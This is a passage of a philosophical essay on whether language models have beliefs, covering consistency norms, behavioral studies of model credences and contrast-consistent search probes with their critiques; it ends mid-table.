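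Davidson makes room for contradictions in a similar way. He distinguishes accepting a contradiction from accepting two contradictory claims while keeping them apart. Suppose Nadia has read a letter that says her illness is serious. She updates her will, but she also plans a long expedition for the following year and tells everyone she is well. Ines could make sense of this by attributing both beliefs to her. The belief that she is ill fits with the letter and the will, and the belief that she is well fits with the expedition. Davidson thinks we have to picture such a mind as containing several partly independent structures of beliefs and desires. Nadia's fear may have caused her to believe that she is well, but it gave her no reason to think so. Each of her contradictory beliefs is intelligible because most of what surrounds it is consistent.

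Cherniak allows more inconsistency in preferences than Davidson does. Davidson doubted that we could clearly say what would convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak thinks people often have preferences like these, and that "their preferences are inconsistent" is sometimes the best explanation of what they say and do. The psychological evidence seems to support Cherniak, although it does not show that all of a person's preferences could be circular.

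Stephen Stich doubted that interpreters should look for rationality. In one of his examples, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. An interpreter who insists that the boy is rational has to find a false belief to explain the error. The boy might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that he has handed over 13 cents, but he might deny both as soon as we asked. Stich thought that we understand the boy easily because we make such slips ourselves. On his view, we attribute beliefs to others by comparing their states with our own, so attribution depends on whether a system resembles us, even if it is not rational. Dennett replied that the intentional stance breaks down in such cases, and that we should not expect any precise belief to lie behind the slip.

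Stich seems to be right about how people usually interpret one another. It is less clear that resembling us is what makes something a believer, since it seems possible for a very alien creature to have beliefs. But if Stich is right about interpretation and language models make mistakes unlike ours, we may find their beliefs harder to describe than a person's, even if they make no more mistakes.

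Cherniak sets a vague threshold for how much inconsistency belief can tolerate. No single failure of inference rules out belief, except perhaps for a few very obvious inferences. Schwitzgebel's in-between cases fit better with the idea that belief is a matter of degree. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) discusses people with Capgras delusion, who insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative but do not work this into their general picture of the world. They may have no theory of who made the switch or why. Some philosophers think such a state is partly like belief and partly like imagination, and the paper suggests placing attitudes along several scales, such as how they respond to evidence and how freely they combine with other beliefs in reasoning.

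Both answers may be right about different things. A system probably needs some minimum consistency to have any beliefs, even if we cannot say exactly how much. Above that minimum, inconsistency on one topic undermines only the beliefs about that topic. If a model's answers about the bridge were inconsistent, we might say that it had no belief about the bridge, or only an in-between one, but still believed that Paris was in France.

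### Is consistent behavior enough?

Besides asking whether a believer needs to be consistent, we can ask whether a system that behaved just like a consistent believer would thereby be one. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defines superficialism as the view that what a system believes depends entirely on readily observable facts about it, not on its deeper structure. He counts Davidson and Dennett as superficialists. On their views, he says, if a figure of solid balsa wood could always act exactly like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, the figure would believe that they are hideous.

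Schwitzgebel is a superficialist too, but he counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so a believer must also be disposed to have the right feelings and thoughts. He defends superficialism by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose your friend Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan acts, feels and thinks just as Trina does but has a very different inner architecture. If we decided that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would need another word for what the two have in common, and we would use that word when choosing a birthday present for either of them.

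Ned Block's 1981 objection to views based on behavior describes a machine that only looks things up. Its programmers would list and store every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. Whenever someone typed a line, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and print its next line. The machine would be as consistent as its programmers wanted, and it would converse as well as a person. Block thought the machine obviously had no intelligence, because all the intelligence in its answers came from its programmers.

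Nobody could build this machine. A keyboard of 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only a tiny fraction of those strings were sensible, there would be far too many to store. Dennett can therefore say that anything we actually meet that talks this well must have a complicated inner organization. This is a good reason to treat conversation as evidence of a mind, but it does not answer Block, who asked what would be true of the machine if it existed. A superficialist who thinks only behavior matters should probably accept that the machine has beliefs.

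Davidson has a different reply, which is that an interpreter learns too little from a conversation by keyboard, because she cannot see what in the world causes the machine's responses. He held that a thing can mean something by its words only if it has a history of interacting with other speakers and with the objects they talk about, and Block's machine has no such history.

Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example is harder to answer in this way. He imagined a normal-looking human body with no working brain, only a radio link to a computer on Mars. The computer stores an instruction for every sequence of stimulation the body could undergo, and each instruction makes the body do what an ordinary person might do. We can add that the body has lived among us for years, picking up cups and talking to its neighbors, so it has the dealings with the world that Davidson asked for. Peacocke thought it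 still had no beliefs.

An interpretationist could reply that we are interpreting the wrong system. The body collapses if we jam the radio signal, so we should interpret the body and the computer together. If a Martian were choosing each movement, we should look for the Martian's beliefs, just as we look for an actor's beliefs behind a character's lines. But the computer in Peacocke's example only looks things up, and adding it to the body gives us something much like Block's machine with arms and legs.

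Lewis can answer Block and Peacocke more easily than Dennett can, because he wanted the best scheme to identify beliefs with physical states. In the lookup machine, no single state seems to play the role of a belief about rain, since each conversation that touches on rain has its own entry. This is probably the most convincing answer to their objection, but interpretationists who give it must accept that what a system believes depends partly on how it produces its behavior, and not on the behavior alone.

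### Which language models ought to be consistent?

Hofweber and colleagues defend the norm claim for some language models and reject it for others. They begin with a reason it might apply to none of them. Human beings learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but a pretrained model is supposed to match its training text, which is full of them. A model with contradictory states might therefore be doing exactly what it should.

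This contrast may look too sharp, since people also learn from books and neighbors that disagree. Hofweber and colleagues answer that even when our evidence conflicts, it is evidence about a coherent world, which we are trying to represent. But most of a model's training text is about that same world, so the difference that matters must be in what our beliefs and the model's states are for. If truth is the standard of correctness for belief, then anyone with two contradictory beliefs has at least one incorrect belief, and a norm of consistency follows from the norm of truth. Hofweber and colleagues think that fine-tuning for truthfulness can give a model's states this standard and that ordinary pretraining does not. They conclude that the norm of consistency applies to models with such fine-tuning but not to models with pretraining alone.

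A similar argument covers credences. We can measure how far a set of credences is from the truth by taking the difference between each credence and 1 (if the claim is true) or 0 (if it is false), squaring the differences and adding them up. Take again the model with a credence of 0.9 that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and 0.8 that it is odd. Replacing these with 0.55 and 0.45 brings the model closer to the truth in either case:

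| | Credences 0.9 and 0.8 | Credences 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| The number is even | 0.65 | 0.405 |
| The number is odd | 0.85 | 0.605 |

In 1998 James Joyce proved that, for any credences that violate the probability axioms, some credences that obey them are closer to the truth whatever the world is like. A believer who aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent, even when she does not know which claims are true.

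Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to assign credences to a model. They ask it "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes, and divide by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. This definition does not require a model's credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. A model can really have a credence of 0.9 in p and 0.8 in not-p, though they hold that credences should be coherent and so count this as a fault in the model. An interpretationist might instead take such numbers as a reason to doubt that the procedure has found the model's credences.

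Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties with applying this norm. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, so their ratings may not be connected closely enough to the truth. A fine-tuned model is also still supposed to reflect its training text, so if it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational, or it may have correctly learned from contradictory writing. Researchers would have to control the consistency of the pretraining text to tell which.

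Superficialists would object to an earlier step in the argument. Schwitzgebel holds that a believer's causal history matters only where it affects the believer's dispositions. If a pretrained model happened to behave exactly like one fine-tuned for truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues could attribute beliefs only to the fine-tuned one, but a superficialist who looked only at behavior would have to treat the two alike.

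### How many attributions are consistent?

Even if the precondition and guide claims are both true, they leave an interpreter with a great deal to decide. For each of ten logically independent claims, we could say that a model believes it, its negation, both or neither, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible attributions. Ruling out attributions that include a contradiction removes about 94% of them and leaves 59,049. If the model has a definite view on every claim, 1,024 consistent attributions still remain, and each has an exact opposite among the others.

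Behavior rules out many of these, but it may not rule out enough. We can say that the trucking company's model believes the bridge is strong enough, and that it answered yes to "too heavy" out of a habit of saying yes. But we could also say that it believes the bridge is too weak, that it answered the other employee out of the same habit, and that it planned the route without taking the truck's weight into account. Both attributions are consistent, so a preference for consistency gives an interpreter no reason to choose between them. She needs some further standard, such as which mistakes are more likely. Consistency is therefore not enough to make an attribution correct, even if every correct attribution must be largely consistent.

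## Do language models behave consistently enough to have beliefs?

A believer needs only some minimum of consistency, so we can't determine whether a language model has beliefs by counting its contradictions. Smolin and Wilder came closer to Dennett's test when they tried to predict some of a model's responses from others.

### One hidden number per case

Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of case. In the first, the model reads a short profile of a patient who may or may not have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who the secret werewolves are, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a survey experiment in social science and judges whether the average result was higher in condition A than in B. They collected 500 cases of each kind and put 16 separate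 prompts about each case to nine models, ranging from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

For the kidney patients, three of the prompts ask how likely the disease is, and the other 13 ask for a decision. One of these simply asks whether to screen the patient. Four set a threshold, for example by telling the model to screen if the probability is at least 20%. Four offer a bet, and four specify how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. Suppose a bet gains 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, the bet is worth taking when

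4p − (1 − p) ≥ 0,

which means when p is at least 0.2. The threshold is also 0.2 if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who followed the instructions and cared only about average results would therefore give matching answers to all three prompts.

Smolin and Wilder write z for the hidden credence that they suppose lies behind all 16 responses to a case. Each response also depends on chance, and once we know z, one response tells us nothing more about another. For a decision, they assume that

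log(P/(1 − P)) = α + β log(z/(1 − z)),

where P is the probability that the model says yes. The number β controls how sharply the model switches from no to yes as z rises, and α and β together fix where it switches. For example, if β is 3 and α is 4.16, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.2. It says yes about 8% of the time when z is 0.1, and about 83% of the time when z is 0.3. When a prompt asks for a probability, they assume that the model's reports scatter around z itself.

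They also require β to be positive, so that a higher credence never makes a yes less likely. This restriction is called monotonicity. Without some restriction on how z relates to the responses, the test would rule out almost nothing, because any set of answers, however contradictory, would fit some z. A number between 0 and 1 can have any digits, so the first digit of z could record the model's answer to the first decision, the second digit its answer to the second, and so on. Such a z would not be a credence in anything. Smolin and Wilder take monotonicity from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which derives it from the assumption that the system roughly maximizes expected utility.

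### Predicting some answers from others

Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other parameters on some of the cases, separately for each model and each kind of case. For the remaining cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases in which the model's responses differed and measured how often the predictions put the two in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. Weaker models did much worse.

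This test can miss a certain kind of inconsistency, because each prompt has its own α and β. If a model took a bet only when its credence was above 50%, whatever the payoffs, we could still predict its bets very well after seeing a few. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test. They used the same α and β for every prompt, put each prompt's implied threshold into the formula, and estimated the parameters from two of the three ways of framing the decision. They then predicted responses to the third framing. In other versions, they held out a whole kind of case, or both a framing and a kind of case. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate, with ranking scores close to 1 and roughly 60% to 80% of the variance explained. Predictions for the weaker models became much less accurate.

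For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder could get from all the other responses together. This suggests that asking such a model what it believes works nearly as well as inferring its beliefs from many decisions. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not noticeably improve the predictions, which counts against the worry that a single credence is too simple.

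The weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. Smolin and Wilder still think it can be useful to attribute degrees of belief to these models, since the models' responses in all the framings rise and fall with the same number. But these models do not seem to hold the beliefs as probabilities that they compare with a threshold.

Smolin and Wilder do not claim to show that language models have beliefs. They accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief, and they take no position on whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They also tested only single decisions about unknowns with two possible values.

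A very simple device could do well on part of the test, which is one reason for skepticism. Suppose a calculator adds up points for a patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes, and compares the total with the threshold in each prompt. Its 13 decisions would be perfectly consistent with one another, but on Davidson's view it could not have beliefs about kidneys, just as a lamp that turns green for light trucks could not have beliefs about a bridge. The case for a language model is stronger, because the same formula also predicts its judgments about werewolves and survey experiments. But the kidney results alone could mean only that the model gives higher numbers to sicker-looking profiles, whichever prompt we use.

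### Acting against stated confidence

Other researchers have found language models much less consistent. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' statements with their actions. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open-source ones. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities a model gave to its possible answers, by sampling, and by asking it directly.

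In Pal and colleagues' first experiment, the models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the market gives it 0.8, the model should bet against the event, because the market overprices it. To check that the models understood the task, Pal and colleagues first had them bet on a fair coin that the market had mispriced. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and only one of the seven models ever chose the wrong side. But on the real questions, no model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its own confidence favored, and the GPT models placed most of theirs on the wrong side.

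A model could reasonably move from 0.6 toward the market's 0.8, but it should still bet against the event, only less. A better explanation is that some models may have bet on whatever they thought likely to happen, even when it was overpriced. If so, the bets do express beliefs about the events, and the models' mistake was in how they acted on them. The coin test could not reveal this mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is more likely. This explanation fits the finding that each model mostly chose the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed how it should value its winnings.

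In the second experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They used it more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was usually moderate and sometimes almost absent. In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to stick with answers they were confident in, but also gave up some confident answers and defended some doubtful ones.

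*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure when wrong answers carry penalties. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering when abstaining would have been better.

These results may reflect models' desires as much as their beliefs. The experiments rest on the assumption that a model wants whatever the prompt tells it to want. A model that strongly preferred giving an answer would also answer too often, even if its beliefs were coherent. We should be cautious about this explanation, because we could make sense of anything by inventing a desire for every odd choice, as Dennett's critics did with the lectern. A preference for answering is more plausible than most, because we can check whether it explains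 a model's behavior in other tasks.

### Changing beliefs and keeping secrets

A believer's credences also have to fit together over time. Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 10% chance of being ill, and that a certain test is positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. If the test is positive, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating credences on evidence, gives

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

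If the model now gives a credence of 0.5, that number conflicts with the three it started from. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured such departures from Bayes' theorem for several ways of getting models to take in evidence. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often led to better results on the tasks that followed. They conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong in some respects. In the example, 0.5 might be closer to the truth than 0.31 if the model was wrong about how many healthy people test positive.

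An interpretationist could treat the 0.5 as the model's real credence and doubt that the numbers it gave for the test expressed its beliefs. Or she could say that the model believed all four numbers and was inconsistent. The first option is more charitable, and it has some support because the model's later behavior fits the 0.5 better. But deciding after the fact which of a model's statements count as expressing its beliefs would be too convenient.

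Models have also done badly in games. In Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Llama 3.1 70B played two-player poker and reported 1,084 beliefs about hands. These beliefs were closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the model should have concluded from its opponent's play. The difference was small, but a good player's beliefs would be closer to the latter. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates matched Bayes' theorem less and less as a game went on. In repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B at first changed its internal beliefs by about the right amount and later changed them too little. Smolin and Wilder included Llama 3.1 70B among their nine models, but they tested single decisions, which could not have shown this change over time.

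Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a version of twenty questions. They gave a model ten numbers, or ten things such as animals, told it to choose one secretly, and had another model ask yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they asked the first model which item it had chosen. They did this in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier replies to that question. The table gives the average percentage of turns on which the reported choice changed.

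| Model | Numbers | Things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

The reported choice changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other, even though its reported choice kept changing. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned another model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its reported choice steady. This reduced the changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but the choice still changed at least once in 95% of games.

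Luo and colleagues describe this as a lack of stable internal beliefs, but their experiment tests whether a model can keep a secret choice. A person who picks a number remembers it, whereas a language model can consult only the text of the conversation, which does not mention the choice, and what it computes from that text. The problem went away when Luo and colleagues put the chosen item in the conversation. The most natural conclusion is that the models had usually not chosen anything, so they had no belief about the choice to lose. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a model has a stable belief about a bridge, a belief it could have learned in training.

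### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies disagree partly because they test different things. Smolin and Wilder's main test allows a model to apply the wrong threshold as long as it does so predictably, whereas Pal and colleagues ask whether a bet is right given the model's stated confidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* makes a related distinction between beliefs that rationalize a system's decisions and beliefs that obey the probability axioms. If a model gave every claim about 0.2 more credence than it should, its credences in a claim and its negation would add up to about 1.4 instead of 1, but its decisions could still follow those credences in an orderly way.

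Smolin and Wilder also told their models to reason before every response, while one of Pal and colleagues' measures of confidence uses a one-letter reply. This difference may matter a great deal, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models that did not reason first updated inaccurately even in simple settings.

The tests also used different models. Pal and colleagues' strongest models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of their seven is among Smolin and Wilder's nine. Smolin and Wilder found that more generally capable models were more coherent, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models violate logical and probabilistic rules less often. So stronger models would probably do better on Pal and colleagues' tests.

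But ability only partly explains consistency. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, a model's consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with its task performance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The correlation with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, was only 0.17. Pal and colleagues suggest that confidence and action may not match because their ways of measuring confidence are poor, or because the models have no fixed confidence that guides their choices. They think both are probably true.

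Smolin and Wilder's results favor the first explanation for the most capable models, at least when they can reason about a single case. Pal and colleagues' experiments would be worth running on the same models. For long interactions, the evidence is weaker and mostly unfavorable.

### Is the consistency borrowed?

A bibliotechnist, who thinks of language models as technologies for passing on human writing, can explain their consistency another way. Medical writers largely agree about who gets kidney disease, so a system that passed on what they wrote could give consistent answers without believing any of them.

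Lederman and Mahowald defend part of this view. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the machine copied it by accident, because the original author was referring to him. They call such meaning derivative, and even a new sentence can have it. Suppose a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, and the program needs no beliefs to produce it.

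They think bibliotechnism has more trouble with newly invented names for new things. Suppose a dispatcher asks the trucking company's model to design a route that avoids the Harrow Mill bridge. The model designs one, calls it the Larkspur Loop, and uses the name in its later instructions to drivers. The name cannot have inherited its reference to this route from the training text, because neither the route nor its name existed when people wrote that text. We can easily explain this if the model intended to name the route and believes that the name refers to it.

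A bibliotechnist might reply that the dispatcher's request gave the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald think that answering the problem makes bibliotechnism so complicated that it is no longer clear why we should hold it. If interpretationism is true, the fact that beliefs and intentions explain the behavior better is evidence that the model has them. Someone who only thinks interpretationism might be true should also become somewhat more confident that the model has beliefs.

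This argument seems stronger than an appeal to consistency alone, since copying a consistent source cannot explain the new name. But it depends on interpretationism, so a representationalist could reject it. It also supports only a few beliefs directly, such as the belief that the Larkspur Loop avoids the bridge.

### Whose beliefs are they?

We have been talking about what "the model" believes, but thousands of conversations can run on the same weights at once. Suppose the company's model plays a cautious safety inspector in one conversation and says the bridge is too weak for a twenty-ton truck. In a second, it plays a cheerful dispatcher and says the bridge is strong enough. In a third, it plays the dispatcher again and says the bridge is too weak.

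If the weights are the believer, that believer has contradicted itself. If each conversation is a separate believer, the three believers disagree with one another, but none has contradicted itself. If the characters are the believers, the inspector has been consistent but the dispatcher has not. On all three views, one believer would be inconsistent if the dispatcher said in a single conversation that the bridge was strong enough, then sent the truck another way because the bridge was too weak.

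Chalmers ties the thing we talk to, which may have only quasi-beliefs, to the conversation. One reason is that a single conversation may run on several computers, and a single computer may handle many conversations, so neither the hardware nor the weights match what a user is talking to. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend a similar option, the virtual instance view. They argue that attention, the mechanism that lets a model's computation for each new token draw on the computations for earlier ones, creates something like psychological connections over the course of a conversation.

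They also think two views based on personas, the characters a model adopts, are promising. One view identifies the mind with a persona within a single conversation, and the other with a persona across all the conversations in which the same model adopts it. They support these views with research on persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to character traits.

In an experiment with split conversations, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five separate times without settling on a number. They then sampled five independent reports of the probability from each piece of reasoning and calculated how much of the variation in the reports depended on which piece came before.

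For example, suppose two conversations about the bridge produce ten reports each. In one case, every report in the first conversation gives a credence of 0.7 and every report in the second gives 0.3. The conversation explains all the variation, and we have two consistent believers who disagree. In another case, each conversation produces five reports of 0.7 and five of 0.3. The conversation explains none of the variation, and neither conversation seems to have a settled credence. If we pooled the twenty reports, the two cases would look the same, with ten reports of 0.7 and ten of 0.3.

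Smolin and Wilder's models fell in between, with the reasoning typically explaining about half of the variation. Some of this may only show that a model can read the reasoning, since it might say that a player is acting suspiciously, and anyone who read that would give a higher probability.

In a further experiment, they predicted some responses from others that followed either the same piece of reasoning or a different one about the same case. The predictions were generally better when the reasoning was the same. This partly answers the worry about the calculator, because the patient's profile was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the improvement. But responses from another conversation still helped, which suggests that the weights give different conversations similar beliefs.

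*From Prompts to Posteriors* found that a model's credences often broke the rules of probability when collected in separate conversations, but that the stronger models' credences were mostly coherent when collected within one dialogue. Part of the reason may be that a model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones match. We might say that the model has more coherent beliefs within a conversation, or only that it remembers what it said.

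An interpreter should attribute beliefs to a unit large enough to show a pattern of belief, and she should prefer the one that best predicts what the model does next. Counting each conversation as a separate believer removes many contradictions, but that is not enough to justify it, since counting each reply separately would remove almost all of them. Davidson's holism rules out single replies as believers because one yes about the bridge could not express a belief on its own. In the branching experiments the best unit was usually the conversation, but for something most conversations agree on, such as the capital of France, it may make just as much sense to attribute the belief to the weights.

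## What does a search for consistency inside a model find?

Smolin and Wilder relied on what models say and decide. But a model may give a false answer even when its activations encode the truth. Training a model to imitate human writing may teach it common misconceptions, and people who rate its answers may reward mistakes they cannot detect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find a model's "beliefs" in its activations without using labels for which claims were true. They argued that truth has a structure few other features of a model are likely to share, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is the clearest case of researchers using consistency as their main guide to what a model believes.

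### How contrast-consistent search works

Suppose the trucking company has hundreds of yes-or-no questions about bridges and does not know the answers. CCS has five steps:

1. Write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". One text in each pair must be true and the other false.
2. Run the model on every text and record its activations at the last token.
3. Average the activations for all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, called normalization, a probe might learn only which word each text ends with.
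4. Set up a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true.
5. Adjust the probe's weights, leaving the model alone, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible.

If p₊ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p₋ is its output for the "No" text, the loss for that pair is

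(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence and is small when at least one output is close to 0. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, the consistency term is 0 and the confidence term is 0.01, so the loss is 0.01. If both outputs are 0.5, the consistency term is still 0, but the confidence term is 0.25. Without the confidence term, a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would have a loss of 0.

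To answer a question, we average p₊ and 1 − p₋ and say yes if the result is above 0.5. But outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss cannot distinguish a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever reading of its outputs agreed better with the known answers, so no probe could score below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could show which reading is correct without known answers, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than A.

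The probe's outputs are not credences either. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and it can reduce this to 0.0001 by outputting 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a strictly proper scoring rule would avoid this problem but requires knowing which statements are true. At best, CCS can identify what a model believes outright.

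### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, including sets on the sentiment of film reviews and on common-sense reasoning. The table leaves out one model whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, adjusted so that it gives each answer half the time | 67.2% |
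| CCS | 71.2% |
| A probe trained on the correct answers | 83.7% |

CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt. Its accuracy typically varied by about 3 percentage points between prompts, compared with 6 for the adjusted answers.

In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They report that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have disrupted the model's answers rather than made it stop giving right answers it still knew.

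They also tried a method that ignores consistency. It subtracts one text's activations from the other's in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Its accuracy was 70.1%, about one percentage point below that of CCS. The consistency requirement therefore seems to have contributed little, as Scott Emmons observed in 2023.

### A perfect score for any yes-or-no feature

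Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favor truth over other features. For any feature that a question either has or lacks, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has a consistency term of (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0. Its confidence term, the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, is also 0 because one of them is always 0. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, even though its answer depends only on whether the question has the feature.

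For example, let the feature be whether the question mentions an animal:

| Question | Correct answer | Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Do sharks have lungs? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe is right half the time, and no probe can have a lower loss.

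A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem, showing that we can make any probe give whatever answers we like without changing its loss. Wherever we want a different answer, we replace each output with 1 minus itself. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, which mean yes, become 0.1 and 0.8, which mean no. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases.

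The original confidence term would change, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The appendix to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* explains that this quirk of the formula pushes outputs downward. A probe that gave every text the same output would do best with 0.4, not 0.5. The appendix corrects this by squaring the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋, which makes the confidence term in the example 0.01 both before and after the change.

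The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a weighted sum of a model's activations could compute them or that training would find them. CCS might still usually find truth in practice, but if so, the reason must be the model, the prompts or the training method, not the loss.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distractors in the data to see what the probes would detect. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained 50 probes for each test from different random starting points.

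One test used film reviews, with texts ending in "positive" or "negative" in place of "Yes" and "No". The word "Banana" was then added to both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both texts in the rest. A probe that responded only to the added word would be inconsistent, because it would give both texts in a pair the same output. To get a low loss, it would have to combine the word with the answer, for example by giving high outputs to "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed" and low outputs to the other two combinations. This is the construction from the theorem. A substantial number of the 50 probes predicted the added word with 100% accuracy, and accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

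In the next test, the prompt said either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes. A probe would give the same results if it detected only whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text.

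They then tried giving Alice an opinion without stating it. In this prompt, Alice sorts short texts by topic but refuses to label anything a company because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. The methods that ignore consistency mostly gave the correct answer.

Probes trained on the correct answers worked well throughout, so the activations contained the information that CCS missed. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. Even a random word at the end of a review was prominent, so prominence doesn't show that a feature is natural.

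Even without planted distractors, real data can contain ones that nobody noticed. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) studied a set of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or result of a third. One example is whether guests are more likely to be gracious or to go hungry after their host serves dinner. CCS usually did little better than chance on these questions. The strongest consistent signal in the activations reflected how unpleasant the chosen event was, and a weaker one predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy.

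Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one part of the loss at a time. On five sets of questions where CCS works well, probes averaged about 96% accuracy with the full loss, 94% with the confidence term alone, and 65% with the consistency term alone. Schouten and Bloem explain that consistency is easy to achieve in directions where the activations hardly vary, because every output is close to 0.5 and any two add up to about 1. The confidence term pushes the probe toward directions where the activations vary a lot. If the two texts in each pair differ mainly in which one is true, truth is likely to be one of those directions.

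### Probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on simple sentences and their negations, using Meta's LLaMA 30B. One kind came from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained probes on sentences labeled true or false. These probes learn from the labels rather than by searching for consistency. The table gives their accuracy across three of the model's layers.

| Topic | Plain sentences | Negated sentences, no negations in training | Negated sentences, some negations in training |
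|---|---|---|---|
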